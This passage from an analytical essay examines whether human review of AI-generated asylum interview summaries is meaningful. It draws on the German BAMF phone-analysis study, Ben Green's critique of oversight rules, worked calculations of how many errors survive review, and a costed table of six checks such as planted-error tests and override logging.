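Yet, as Scheel points out, the result affected which questions the caseworker asked and in what order. The caseworker said he looks for three arguments and ends the hearing once he has them. If a phone report leads him to three arguments for refusal, he may stop before the applicant mentions a fact in her favour. Another applicant might have an innocent explanation for every contact but get no chance to give it until the caseworker has made up his mind.

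This evidence counters the claim that machines decide, but it doesn't show that caseworkers catch the machines' mistakes. A caseworker with full authority over a result can still misread it. The study was also small, relied partly on caseworkers' accounts of their own work, and dates from before language models entered asylum offices. Scheel himself argues that the tools treat applicants as people who can't be trusted to tell the truth, and that they should not exist. A Berlin court ruled in 2021 that BAMF had acted unlawfully in analysing an Afghan woman's phone, and Germany's highest administrative court confirmed the ruling in 2023.

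### Can an oversight rule make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask, but that a government can still point to the human overseer to justify a faulty or controversial tool. The rule then protects the tool from criticism without correcting its faults. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

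The argument fits the British debate quite well. Ministers defend ACS partly by saying that caseworkers make every decision. That would be true whether 1% or 50% of the summaries were wrong, so the public can't judge from it how safe the summaries are.

Before the agency adopts a tool, Green would require the agency to show that the tool is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then give the public a chance to review the evidence.

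One reply is that his first premise is too strong. The 2025 survey found that experts doing familiar work sometimes resist bad advice, and the Berlin caseworkers rejected a function they thought worthless. Another reply is that imperfect oversight is better than none. If caseworkers catch half of the bad summaries, abolishing their review would let that half through as well.

In the Los Angeles results, even people who couldn't tell good suggestions from bad did better with a mediocre chatbot than without one. A tool with weak oversight might therefore still improve decisions on average. But in asylum cases, an average improvement could mean more correct grants for applicants with ordinary claims and more wrongful refusals for those with unusual ones, and most people would not weigh these equally.

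None of these replies refutes Green's main point that a government shouldn't assume oversight works. But they suggest he is wrong if he means that oversight can't work. The share of errors that reviewers catch varies by task and person, and an authority can measure it.

### How many errors get through?

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 summaries and 100 of them contain a material error, one that could change the outcome. The number that survive review is:

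remaining errors = original errors × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

| Share caught | Errors caught | Errors that remain | Summaries still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 in 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | About 1 in 12 |

All three authorities could truthfully say that a human reviews every summary, but the third would pass on eight times as many errors as the first.

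A better model won't necessarily solve the problem. If a new version made 50 material errors but caseworkers trusted it so much that they caught only 20% of them, 40 would remain, four times as many as with the worse model and the most careful reviewers. An authority that upgrades its model should therefore measure the catch rate again.

Caseworkers also miss material facts when they have no summary. If they would do so in 30 of the 1,000 transcripts, reviewers would have to catch at least 70 of the 100 errors for the summaries to do no net harm. Nobody has published how often caseworkers miss such facts, or how often reviewers catch such errors, in asylum interviews.

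### Turning "meaningful" into something an authority can test

If six conditions were met, people could check whether oversight is real. Meeting each condition takes time, and ACS saved caseworkers only about 23 minutes per claim in its pilot. The other times in this table are assumptions.

| Condition | How to check it | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers read the source before the output | The system unlocks the summary only after they have opened the whole transcript | Up to 23 minutes |
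| They have time to disagree | Managers adjust targets for claims in which a caseworker rejects the output | 3 minutes |
| Overriding carries no penalty | Accepting and rejecting both require one sentence of reasons, and neither affects appraisals | 1 minute |
| The authority records override rates | The software logs them by office, language and nationality | Almost nothing |
| Testers plant errors | They count how many caseworkers find | 1 minute |
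| The applicant can correct the output | She sees the summary before the decision, with an interpreter | 20 minutes |

Reading the transcript first is the most direct protection against a misleading summary, but it probably takes up all the time the summary would save. Making a judgment before seeing the system's output takes much less time when that output is short. For example, an immigration officer could take less than a minute to write down their own estimate of Yusuf's age before seeing the software's.

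The 3 minutes for disagreement is an average that assumes one summary in ten needs correcting and each correction takes half an hour. The average matters less than who has to find the time. If a caseworker's weekly target makes no allowance for that half hour, accepting a doubtful summary is easier than correcting it. Asking for reasons only when someone overrides the tool would also make accepting its output easier than overriding it.

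Override rates are easy to collect, but they can be misread. If 10% of summaries contain a material error and caseworkers correct only 2% of all summaries, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. A rate of 10% would look better, but caseworkers might be changing the wrong summaries. Open Rights Group warns that caseworkers' edits can influence later prompts. If so, developers would learn mostly about the errors that caseworkers notice, and omissions could persist.

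Testers can plant errors to measure how often caseworkers catch them, which override rates don't show. They could remove a decisive fact from some summaries of closed cases, then ask caseworkers to review the summaries as usual. Gosciak and colleagues used essentially this method with their fixed suggestions. Twenty test summaries per 1,000 claims, at an hour each, would add a little over a minute of work per claim. If caseworkers caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. Planting errors in live claims would be more realistic, but someone would have to guarantee that the correct version reached the caseworker before the decision.

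Letting applicants correct the summary is expensive because it requires an interpreter, but applicants can then point out questions that were never asked, as well as omissions from the summary. Halima could say that nobody asked her what the militiamen said. The other safeguards are unlikely to fix an interview that followed the wrong line of questioning.

The six conditions would add about 48 minutes per claim, more than twice what ACS saves. An authority could reduce this by showing the summary only to applicants it intends to refuse. If that were half of them, the average time for this step would fall from 20 minutes to 10. Without the rule that caseworkers read the transcript first, the total would be about 15 minutes, leaving 8 of the 23 minutes ACS saves. Dropping that rule is defensible only if the planted errors show that caseworkers who start with the summary still catch most omissions.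 If they don't, they have to read the transcript first, and the time saving disappears.

Tests with planted errors would still miss cases like Halima's fast-track claim, in which every output was accurate. To detect that kind of influence, researchers could give two groups of caseworkers the same closed files with different but equally accurate summaries, one opening with nationality and the other with the killing. If one group granted 50% of the claims and the other 40%, the order of the facts would be changing outcomes. Detecting that gap would take nearly 400 decisions in each group. At two hours per decision, the test would take about 1,600 hours, roughly the time ACS saves on 4,200 claims. But an authority would need to run it only once for each major version of the tool.
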